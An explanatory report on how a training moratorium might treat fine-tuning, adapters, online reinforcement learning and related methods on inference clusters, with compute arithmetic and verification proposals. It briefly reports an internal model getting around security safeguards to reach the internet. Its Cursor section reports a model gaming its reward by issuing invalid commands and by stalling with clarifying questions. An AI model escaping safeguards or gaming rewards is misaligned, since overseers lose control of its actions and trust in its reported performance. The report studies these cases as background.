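# Fine-tuning, adapters and continual learning on inference clusters under a training moratorium

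## What a training moratorium would stop and what it would leave running

A training moratorium is an agreed ban on training AI models beyond a stated limit, while still allowing people to use existing models. No such ban is in force, but several groups have written proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with the United States and China as its first members. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The treaty would treat making models separately from running them, but much ordinary commercial work involves both.

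A software company might rent a language model from an AI provider to help answer support requests. The model writes well but has little information about the company's products, so the company sends the provider 20,000 old support tickets with its staff's replies and asks for a version that answers the way the staff do. The provider trains it on a few of the chips that normally serve its users. Within the hour, the company has a slightly different model and the chips are serving users again. A moratorium has to allow or forbid this job, and the rule "no training, but inference is fine" is a poor guide to which.

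### Weights, inference and training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Running a finished model this way is called inference, or serving when the output goes to a user. Inference reads the weights but doesn't change them, however many questions the model answers.

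Training changes the weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the prediction was, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, starts from more or less random weights and goes through trillions of tokens of broad text. Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning, such as the support-ticket job, uses a smaller and usually specialized set of examples. In RL, the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

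### What would stop and what would keep running

Under the MIRI draft, each country would move every sizeable group of AI chips into facilities that it declares to an international body. An inference cluster would be a group of chips that its operator has declared as serving models. Inspectors would have cameras, power measurements and the operators' statements of what each chip is doing, and they could rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. Large new training runs would end, but existing services would continue, so most users would notice little change at first. Scher and colleagues name the existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the chips.

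Under the draft's harsh default, though, an operator must switch off chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what those chips are doing. If allowing fine-tuning made this harder to verify, a provider could therefore have to stop its ordinary service as well.

A lot of hardware would also need a new use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. The simplest proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a temporary pause in which companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave idle whatever they cannot sell.

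Companies have already voluntarily delayed particular training runs, a much narrower step than a moratorium. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic's current models stay available during the delay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees; Lifland's group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, with an international deal to follow.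 Anthropic's delay is an easy case because pre-training a new frontier model is clearly distinct from serving customers.

AI companies run inference for their own use as well as for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that these companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, with internal inference listed separately from customer traffic. Internal inference covers test runs, the company's own coding agents, and rollouts, which are the attempts a model generates during RL. A rollout uses a chip in the same way as other inference, but it is also a stage of training. The accounts would also separate out the customer traffic that the company later trains on. A moratorium that permits inference without specifying whom it may serve and how its output may be used would leave a large part of RL untouched.

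### Where the support tickets fall

Read literally, the MIRI draft counts the ticket job as training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their definition of frontier methods excludes prompting because it changes no parameters, so the company could paste tickets into the model's input as often as it liked. Size matters only at the next step, when the draft applies thresholds that the job falls far below.

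The ban's purpose, however, suggests that fine-tuning for customer service should be allowed. The treaty exists to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a model that has learned one firm's refund policy is no closer to that. Many people would think a rule meant to prevent human extinction was badly aimed if it shut down helpdesk customization, and businesses that had bought such services would complain to their governments.

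Inspectors would find the wording even harder to apply. Scher and colleagues have them first ask whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. After the ticket job, every weight in the company's model may differ slightly from the original. If that makes it a new AI, serving it is also suspect, because it didn't exist when the moratorium began. If it still counts as the existing AI, then by the same reasoning it would still count after the next job and after the thousandth, and the word "existing" would gradually stop excluding anything.

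AI Futures Project's proposal has a related problem. It has companies agree not to train on customer data, to keep them from improving their models under the guise of serving customers. Read literally, this forbids fine-tuning a model on a client's tickets, since the tickets are customer data. But the pledge is meant to stop a company from using its customers' traffic to train its own next model, and a provider that fine-tunes a separate copy for one client and keeps nothing does not do that.

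Earlier work mostly avoided the problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how inspectors could confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run. They focused on pre-training and noted that agreements might later have to deal with post-training or inference.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of a training run is its compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

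Sending one token through a model (a forward pass) uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this estimate. Only active parameters count because some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and the unused weights require no arithmetic.

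Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer traces the error from the model's output back toward its input. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, works through the cost for a single layer with n weights. The forward step takes 2n FLOP. On the way back the computer needs two results: how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry on to the layer before, and how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can change them. Each calculation is as large as the forward step. The backward pass comes to 4n, twice the forward pass, and the total to 6n. Summed over the whole model:

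- inference ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed
- full training ≈ 6 × N × tokens read, counting a token again each time the model reads it

These shortcuts are decent approximations. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the 6N rule with a count built up from the model's components and finds little difference. The main omission is attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. By that paper's formula, for a 70-billion-parameter model of typical shape (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide), attention adds about 4 percent on texts of 4,096 tokens and would nearly double the count on texts of 100,000 tokens. Support tickets are short, so the omission hardly matters here.

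The multiplier also depends on the method. Adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones fixed, use somewhat less than 6N per token. RL uses more. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), two common RL methods use 8N and 14N because they run other models alongside the one in training. The same paper includes search methods that need only forward passes and use 2N per token, the same as inference. Because these methods change the weights without a backward pass, training has to be defined by the change in weights, and the MIRI text accordingly covers "gradient-based or other search/learning methods".

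Suppose the model in the ticket job has 70 billion parameters, all active, and the 20,000 tickets average 500 tokens each, which makes 10 million tokens. The provider trains on them three times, a normal number of repeats for fine-tuning.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would have cost

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

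Both model and job are hypothetical, but the scale is realistic. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025. They also reckon that sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP if they run at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate:

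| Work on the 70-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the support tickets | 1.3 × 10^19 | about 13 minutes |
| Serving one billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^20 | about 2.5 hours |
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 12.6 years |

The times are idealized, since real workloads, especially serving, tend to use chips less efficiently. The ratios are more reliable. Pre-training takes 500,000 times as much computation as the ticket job, whatever the model's size, because it processes 15 trillion tokens rather than 30 million. The ticket job takes no more computation than serving 90 million tokens, which would be a small fraction of a busy cluster's daily work.

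The ratio does not measure how much the model gains. Pre-training starts from nothing, but fine-tuning starts with everything the model learned in pre-training, so a small amount of it might have a large effect or might change little beyond the model's tone.

### Three answers

Under *frozen weights*, nobody may change any weights on an inference cluster, so the software company has to put its tickets into the prompt instead. Under a *small-training allowance*, providers may update weights up to a stated cap, and the ticket job is small enough to be allowed. Under *judgment by purpose or measured capability*, a regulator allows the job because it serves a helpdesk, or because tests show that the updated model is no more dangerous than the original.

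Existing proposals roughly match each of these answers. The pause that AI Futures Project describes comes closest to frozen weights. The MIRI draft sets an allowance, leaving runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised and banning post-training only above 10^23 FLOP. Dean and Larsen sort work by whether it advances AI capabilities, but concede that such work is hard to define crisply.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If 10^19 FLOP of fine-tuning can give a model a dangerous skill, a compute cap limits the wrong quantity, and the remaining options are to freeze the weights or test every update. If it can't, one such job is harmless, and the concern is how updates accumulate. Half a million fine-tuning jobs on helpdesk tickets use as much compute as the original pre-training, but producing half a million separate copies, each tuned for a different helpdesk, is very different from applying every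 update in turn to one model.

These options also differ in how hard they are to inspect. Under a freeze, inspectors check whether today's weights match yesterday's, which is fairly simple. An allowance requires them to measure how much training took place, and a purpose test requires them to judge what it was for, which is harder still when the operator has reasons to describe the work favorably.

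A freeze would also have downsides, and weighing them is partly a question of values. Customers would lose a service that many of them find useful. A provider that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model it was serving to millions of people could filter the outputs or withdraw the model, but it could not train the flaw away.

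## How a deployed model is changed: fine-tuning, adapters, online updates and memory

A provider has several ways to make a model answer support tickets the way a company's staff do. It can retrain every weight, or train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. It can keep updating the model based on how users react, or leave the weights as they are and include old tickets in the model's input. These methods need different hardware and leave different files behind, and some are much harder than others to classify as training.

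### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning repeats a short cycle. For the ticket job, the computer takes a batch of perhaps 32 tickets and runs a forward pass, which gives the model's probability for each next token in the staff's replies. It then calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted. The usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with 0.01 contributes 4.6.

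The backward pass works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer then changes the weights. Adam, the most common one, keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, each update is

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

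η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about η per step, while one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. With 32 tickets per batch, three passes through 20,000 tickets take 1,875 steps. The computer then saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the new weights, and the provider loads it onto serving chips.

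Memory is the main obstacle to doing this on a serving machine. Serving the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 GB at two bytes per weight. Training it in the usual mix of number formats takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for m and v. That comes to 1,120 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two chips can just about hold the model for serving, but training needs at least 14. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a similar rule of thumb: full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, in a different arrangement. (Thinking Machines, an AI company that Mira Murati founded, sells fine-tuning.)

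If the job runs on several copies of the model at once, the copies must also exchange gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, contrast this with serving, where each copy can handle its own users' requests without exchanging data with the others.

A provider that wants to fully fine-tune a model on an inference cluster has to take chips out of service and rearrange them. It then has a 140 GB model that only one customer wants. A hundred such models would need 14 TB of storage and at least 200 chips, many of them idle most of the day.

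### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the most common way to train an adapter. A model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes the original matrix W0 and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and the rank r is 16. Then A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the 8,192 incoming numbers into 16, and B expands those 16 into 8,192.

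- Frozen numbers in W0: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864
- Trained numbers in A and B: 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, or about 0.4 percent as many

The product BA has the same shape as W0, so it can change all 67 million entries, but its effect has to pass through those 16 intermediate numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. In practice a constant also multiplies BA to set the adapter's strength.

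Full fine-tuning takes three equal calculations per token: the forward pass, the error for the layer's inputs and the gradient for its weights. For a square matrix of width d, Thinking Machines puts each at d² multiply-adds. LoRA still needs the first two. The input has to pass through the frozen weights, and the error has to travel back through them to reach adapters in earlier layers. But since W0 will not change, the computer can skip its gradient and do a much smaller calculation for A and B:

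- full fine-tuning: 3d² ≈ 201 million multiply-adds per token
- LoRA: 2d² + 6dr ≈ 134 million + 0.8 million = 135 million

Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so LoRA takes about 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for full fine-tuning. This reduces the ticket job from 1.3 × 10^19 to 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or from about 13 minutes to 9 on the same sixteen chips. The time saved can be smaller in practice than the one-third reduction in FLOP. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, each chip processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 without it, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token.

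The saving in memory matters more for a moratorium, because it means an inference cluster already has nearly everything it needs to train adapters. Training stores gradients and running averages only for A and B, so Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the weights alone. Thinking Machines likewise finds that LoRA training fits on a set of chips only slightly larger than the one used for serving.

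Adapters can also be large, because the rank is a setting. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its rank-1 adapter has 3 million numbers, but a rank-256 adapter across all layers has 700 million, nearly 9 percent of the model's size. By the formula above, LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning until r reaches d/6. For the example matrix, that is a rank of about 1,365, where A and B together hold a third as many numbers as W0. A treaty rule that permitted "adapters" without limiting their size would permit something close to full fine-tuning.

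### Many customers on one base model

If the 0.4 percent ratio held throughout the 70-billion-parameter model, the support-ticket adapter would have about 270 million numbers and occupy 0.55 GB. A server can load the 140 GB base model once and keep dozens of such adapters beside it. When requests from a bank, an airline and the software company arrive together, the chips multiply all of them by W0 in one batch, then add the output of each customer's own B and A to that customer's result. This adds about 0.4 percent to the arithmetic. Common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang already support this.

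Adapters also reduce storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 full versions of GPT-3 would take 35 TB, whereas one base model with 100 small adapters would take 354 GB. A provider can therefore afford to keep a customized model even for a customer who sends only ten questions a day.

Training can share hardware in the same way. Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, uses LoRA so that several customers' training runs can share one pool of chips. Customers write their own training programs from a few basic commands. One runs a forward and a backward pass, and another generates text, which is ordinary inference.

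A provider can merge an adapter into the model by calculating W0 + BA once and replacing W0 with the sum. Apart from rounding, the outputs are the same as with a separate adapter. Hu and colleagues recommend merging where speed matters, because the merged model does no extra work per token. Subtracting BA later restores the original weights. However, a merged model serves only one customer, so other customers' requests can no longer easily share its batch.

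Merging an adapter into the base model makes the change harder to inspect. If the adapter is kept separate, the base model stays bit-for-bit identical to the one the operator declared, which an inspector can confirm by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, and the adapter is an additional file of known size. Merging the same adapter changes almost every number in the affected matrices, so the fingerprint no longer matches. An inspector who also has the original model could subtract it from the merged one and measure the rank of the difference. But a provider can train another adapter on the merged model and merge that too, and over repeated rounds the total change may not stay low-rank.

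### Reinforcement learning on live use

The old tickets contain the answers the company wants the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. In common versions, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts. One Thinking Machines experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

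Much of this work is inference. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, or 4N with LoRA, so if the trainer trains on every attempt once, generation makes up between a quarter and a third of the arithmetic. Its share of chip time is usually much larger, because the model generates one token at a time and the chips must read its weights from memory at each step, whereas the training pass can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together.

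If users supply both the prompts and the reactions that serve as scores, generating attempts and serving customers become the same activity. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has documented two systems that work this way. One is Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

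0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25 percent. The production system uses a more complicated reward based on the same principle. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

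Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights. The company tests the new version for regressions and, if the results are good, releases it to users. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

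These are modest gains, but the loop also changed the model in ways nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. In another case, it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. However, any version an inspector tested would have been out of date by the next day.

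Frequent updates also make it hard to say how large a training run is. Suppose a provider ran this kind of loop on the 70-billion-parameter model, training once on 2 billion tokens per cycle. Each update would take 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 FLOP at which supervision begins under the MIRI draft. With an update every five hours, the total would pass 10^22 FLOP within two and a half days. After a year it would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a quarter of the compute used to pre-train the model.

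Companies also run RL in simulation. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it in more complex simulated environments than before. A company can therefore do a lot of RL without pre-training a frontier model. Jackson and Trapani's team turned to live data because they could simulate a computer fairly easily but not a user. If a moratorium stopped simulated RL on research clusters but not live RL on inference clusters, companies could keep training on the more realistic data.

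### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and those with no recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it in July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For self-serve customers, the effect is close to that of a freeze that exempts existing versions, though OpenAI is acting without a treaty.

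Other large providers continue to sell weight updates. Google customers can fine-tune Gemini models on their own examples, choosing the adapter size and other settings. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google also offers RL on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the customer writes the function that scores the model's attempts. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the result as an adapter that runs on the existing serving infrastructure. Customers can also use one tuned model as the base for the next job, which Google calls continuous tuning. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

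AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers step in earlier in training. They can start from unfinished checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, including ones from partway through pre-training, and train them on large volumes of their own raw text. They can also choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning and run several rounds in sequence. For smaller jobs, *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a reinforcement learning service that takes up to 20,000 prompts and lets customers deploy the finished model with one click.

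Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for customers who already use them. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and opened it to fine-tuning on Tinker the same day (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Anyone with enough chips can fine-tune an open model like Inkling without a provider.

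Customer fine-tuning in late 2026 ranges from training a small adapter on a few hundred examples to something close to continued pre-training. A treaty clause that exempted "customer fine-tuning" by name would cover this whole range.

### Learning while answering

Several research methods make weight updates part of answering a question. In test-time training, a user might give the model a puzzle with a few solved examples. A program turns those examples into a small training set, trains an adapter on it for a few steps, uses the adapted model to answer the puzzle and then deletes the adapter. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 tokens this way would take about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly as much as generating 20,000 tokens. A service that did this for every request could carry out millions of tiny training runs a day without keeping any of the adapted models.

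Other designs build the updating into the model's layers. An ordinary language model keeps a growing record of the text it has read. In the newer designs, some layers keep a matrix S of fixed size, which changes with each token. For every token the layer produces two lists of numbers: k, which works as a label, and v, the content to store under that label. Multiplying S by k gives the content that S currently holds under the label, and the layer corrects the error:

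S ← S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ

This update is one gradient step on half the squared error between Sk and v, the same kind of operation as in fine-tuning, except that it happens while the model reads. Without the Sk term, the formula becomes S ← S + ηvkᵀ, a running sum that engineers have long described as a form of memory called linear attention. This small change to the formula makes the update look like recording information rather than training.

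Models with such layers are already in ordinary use. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from 2025, applies a version of the error-correcting rule in three of every four layers. Serving the model involves a long series of gradient steps on S, which starts afresh with each new text. The much larger set of weights that produce k and v stays fixed.

Google's Nested Learning, a research program published in 2025, describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change with every token, some after many tokens, and others only rarely. An ordinary model has only two speeds after release, because its record of the current text changes constantly and its weights don't change at all. If a model had several speeds in between, "frozen weights" would have no obvious meaning, and inspectors would need to know which parts the operator had promised not to change.

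In SEAL, a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model given a new document writes its own training examples and can also choose settings such as the learning rate. A program then fine-tunes the model on those examples with LoRA. An outer reinforcement learning loop rewards the model for writing examples that improve its answers after fine-tuning. The weight updates are ordinary, but no person chooses the training data or decides what a particular update is for, so a rule that permits or forbids updates according to their purpose would be hard to apply.

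Cartridges, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2025, trains a key-value cache and leaves all of the model's weights unchanged. This cache holds the numbers that the model's attention layers store for each token of a document so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones, and it gets very large for long documents. To make a cartridge, the computer starts with a much shorter cache and treats its numbers as trainable. It runs forward and backward passes through the frozen model and adjusts the cache until the model answers questions about the document much as if it had read the whole text. The server then loads the finished cartridge like any other cache.

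A cartridge can be as large as an adapter. A 70-billion-parameter model of a common design stores about 164,000 numbers per token, so a cartridge 2,048 tokens long has about 336 million trained numbers, compared with 270 million in the support-ticket adapter. Training the cartridge also takes about as much computation per token as LoRA, because both methods backpropagate the error through the same frozen weights.

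### Learning without changing any weights

The software company could also get much of what it wants from text alone. It could put a few dozen good tickets into the prompt for the model to imitate. It could use retrieval, in which a search program finds the old tickets most similar to each new question and adds them to the prompt. Or it could let the model write notes in a memory file after each conversation ("customers on the old plan can't export reports") and read them before the next one.

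These methods can use more computation than fine-tuning. Putting 100 tickets of 500 tokens each into the prompt adds 50,000 tokens, or about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, to each request. After 1,200 requests, the company would have used as much compute as the LoRA job. Providers avoid most of this extra computation by storing the key-value cache for the repeated text. Even so, a ban on small fine-tuning jobs could slightly increase the load on inference clusters.

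A memory file can also last much longer than a weight update. Its notes may build up for years and many users may share them, while a test-time adapter disappears after one answer. An outside observer would probably say that the model with the notes was the one that had learned something. A product name doesn't show whether the weights changed either. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reported in November on Microsoft's updates to "agentic AI continuous improvement", which could equally describe new weights, new prompts or better notes.

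### Where the treaty definition is unclear

Applied literally, the MIRI draft's test of whether a process "optimizes an AI's parameters" gives a clear answer for most of the methods:

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts | Is it a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Until the provider replaces the model | Yes |
| LoRA | Added matrices A and B | As long as the provider keeps the adapter | Yes |
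| Merging an adapter | The base model's weights | Until someone subtracts the adapter | Apparently not |
| RL on user feedback | All weights, or an adapter | Often only until the next update | Yes, but its boundaries are unclear |
| Test-time training | A temporary adapter | One request | Yes |
| SEAL | An adapter or the model's weights | As long as the provider keeps the change | Yes |
| Layers that learn while reading | The matrix S | One text or conversation | Unclear |
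| Cartridges | A stored cache | As long as the provider keeps the file | Unclear |
| Prompts, retrieval, memory files | Text | Any length of time | No |

It is unclear whether the draft covers cartridges and the matrix S, because it is hard to say what counts as a parameter. The draft describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", with weights and biases as examples. A cartridge, which is a trained cache, arguably fits this description because it affects what every attention layer passes on. But an ordinary cache, which the model produces whenever it reads a prompt, has the same effect, and the draft is plainly meant to permit prompting. Unlike an ordinary cache, a cartridge is optimized by a gradient method, as an adapter is. Cartridges and adapters are also similar in size and cost, so it would be odd to forbid one and allow the other.

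The same reasoning doesn't work for layers that learn while reading, because a gradient step changes S too. If S counts as a parameter, anyone who serves Qwen3-Next is training it, and a strict freeze would take an ordinary commercial model off the market because of a detail in its design. Drafters could avoid this by counting only optimized numbers that the operator keeps after the request ends. That rule would cover adapters and cartridges and exempt S, but it would also exempt test-time training, which the present wording includes. For designs like Nested Learning, drafters would still have to decide how long the numbers can persist before they count.

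Merging an adapter into a model changes billions of weights by simple addition and optimizes nothing. The training took place earlier, perhaps in another building, so an operator that only loads or merges finished adapters carries out no training run under this wording, though the model it serves may change every day. Quantization, in which providers round weights to fewer digits to make serving cheaper, is just as hard to classify. Simple rounding alters nearly every weight without optimizing any, but more careful methods choose the rounded values to reduce errors on sample text, which is a kind of optimization. A treaty meant to control which models an inference cluster runs needs a rule about the files on the cluster as well as one about training.

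For RL on user feedback, it is hard to decide where the training process begins. If it includes generating the attempts, then Cursor's ordinary service to its customers is partly a training run, and its computation should count toward the limit. If it starts only with the weight update, much of the computation goes uncounted. The answer may also depend on later decisions. A provider could store a month of conversations with no plans for them and then decide to train on them. Under the broader definition, that month of ordinary serving would retroactively become part of a training run.

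## The case for frozen weights on inference clusters

The strictest approach regulates model files, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining training. A treaty body keeps a list of approved models, and a declared inference cluster may run only models on that list. Anyone who wants to change a model's weights has to do it at another site under supervision or, in the harshest version, wait for the moratorium to end.

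Each entry on the list would need a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and another of the program that runs them. The chips could load or store other data only if the approved program can reproduce it from the approved weights and the logged text. An ordinary key-value cache and the matrix S in Qwen3-Next pass this test, because running the same prompt again recreates them. A customer's adapter, a cartridge and a merged model all fail, and a quantized copy needs its own entry. Test-time training passes only if the approved program includes it, so whoever approves the programs has to check them for training steps.

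### Reasons for a flat ban

Under this rule, an inspector never has to estimate how dangerous an update is. An adapter for support tickets and an adapter trained on virology papers are both missing from the list, so neither may run. Somebody still has to decide which models go on the list. The easiest method is to include every model in service on the day the moratorium began. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for rival states, describes a stricter method in which AI systems need approval before deployment, even for internal use, and might get it by passing a standard set of evaluations. Somebody would then have to estimate danger again, but only once per model instead of once per customer.

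AI Futures Project considers limits on compute more "black-and-white" than expert risk assessments, so a government would find it harder to use them against a company it disliked, and corruption would be easier to catch.

Fixed weights also make a cluster's work easier to check. A model's answer depends on the weights, the program, the prompt and the random numbers that select each token. Inspectors with a record of all four can run the same request again and compare the results. They need only a sample. If they rerun a random one in every 1,000 answers, and an unlisted model has produced 5,000 answers, the chance that they pick none of those is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. (They still have to recognize the wrong model's output when they see it.)

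Inspectors can also check a changing model by rerunning its answers, but they need the exact version that produced each one. If a provider updated a 70-billion-parameter model every five hours, the interval Cursor uses for Composer, it would produce about 1,750 versions a year, or 245 TB of weights. Storing that much is affordable, but a matching answer shows only which version produced it. Inspectors would still have to find out where each version came from and whether the treaty allowed it.

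Another argument is that any exception gives a violator an innocent explanation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so states need a way to check an operator's claim to be doing only inference. If the treaty bans all training on a cluster, any sign of training there is evidence of a violation. If it allows fine-tuning, an operator caught training will presumably say that it is the permitted kind, and inspectors will have to work out whether that is true.

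Even a small exception can allow a lot of computation. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s is allowed to use 1 percent of its chips for customer fine-tuning. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those 100 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is about half the computation needed to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model, and 31 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

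Finally, nobody knows how much training is safe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that even if inspectors can prove that a model's training stayed below a compute limit, someone has to show separately that the limit addresses the danger. Negotiators who choose 10^22 FLOP have to defend it against those who would prefer 10^21 or 10^23. A limit of zero is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on an estimate that new research might overturn.

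But a ban on all training is hard to verify. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, because inspectors who rely on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell a small violation from noise. They think inspectors might be able to verify a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A 13-minute fine-tuning job is far below the scale they consider. The best reply is probably that a secret adapter has little effect until someone uses it, and inspectors can then sample its answers like any others. This reply is weaker when a company trains an adapter on the cluster and uses it elsewhere.

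### Who holds which part

Most of the people who make parts of this argument don't advocate its conclusion, a ban on customer fine-tuning, although several of their designs imply one.

Proposals for approved-model lists come mainly from researchers who design verification systems. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting chips to models an international authority has approved, and want work on inference-only chips to begin early. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims an operator might have to prove: that its chips do only inference, that the model it serves is a specific one that has passed evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. The first two together amount to a freeze, while the third would suit a treaty that allows some training. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, doesn't choose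 between them and asks governments and companies which claims matter most. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center, so that inspectors can check declared work against it. They leave open which work a treaty should allow.

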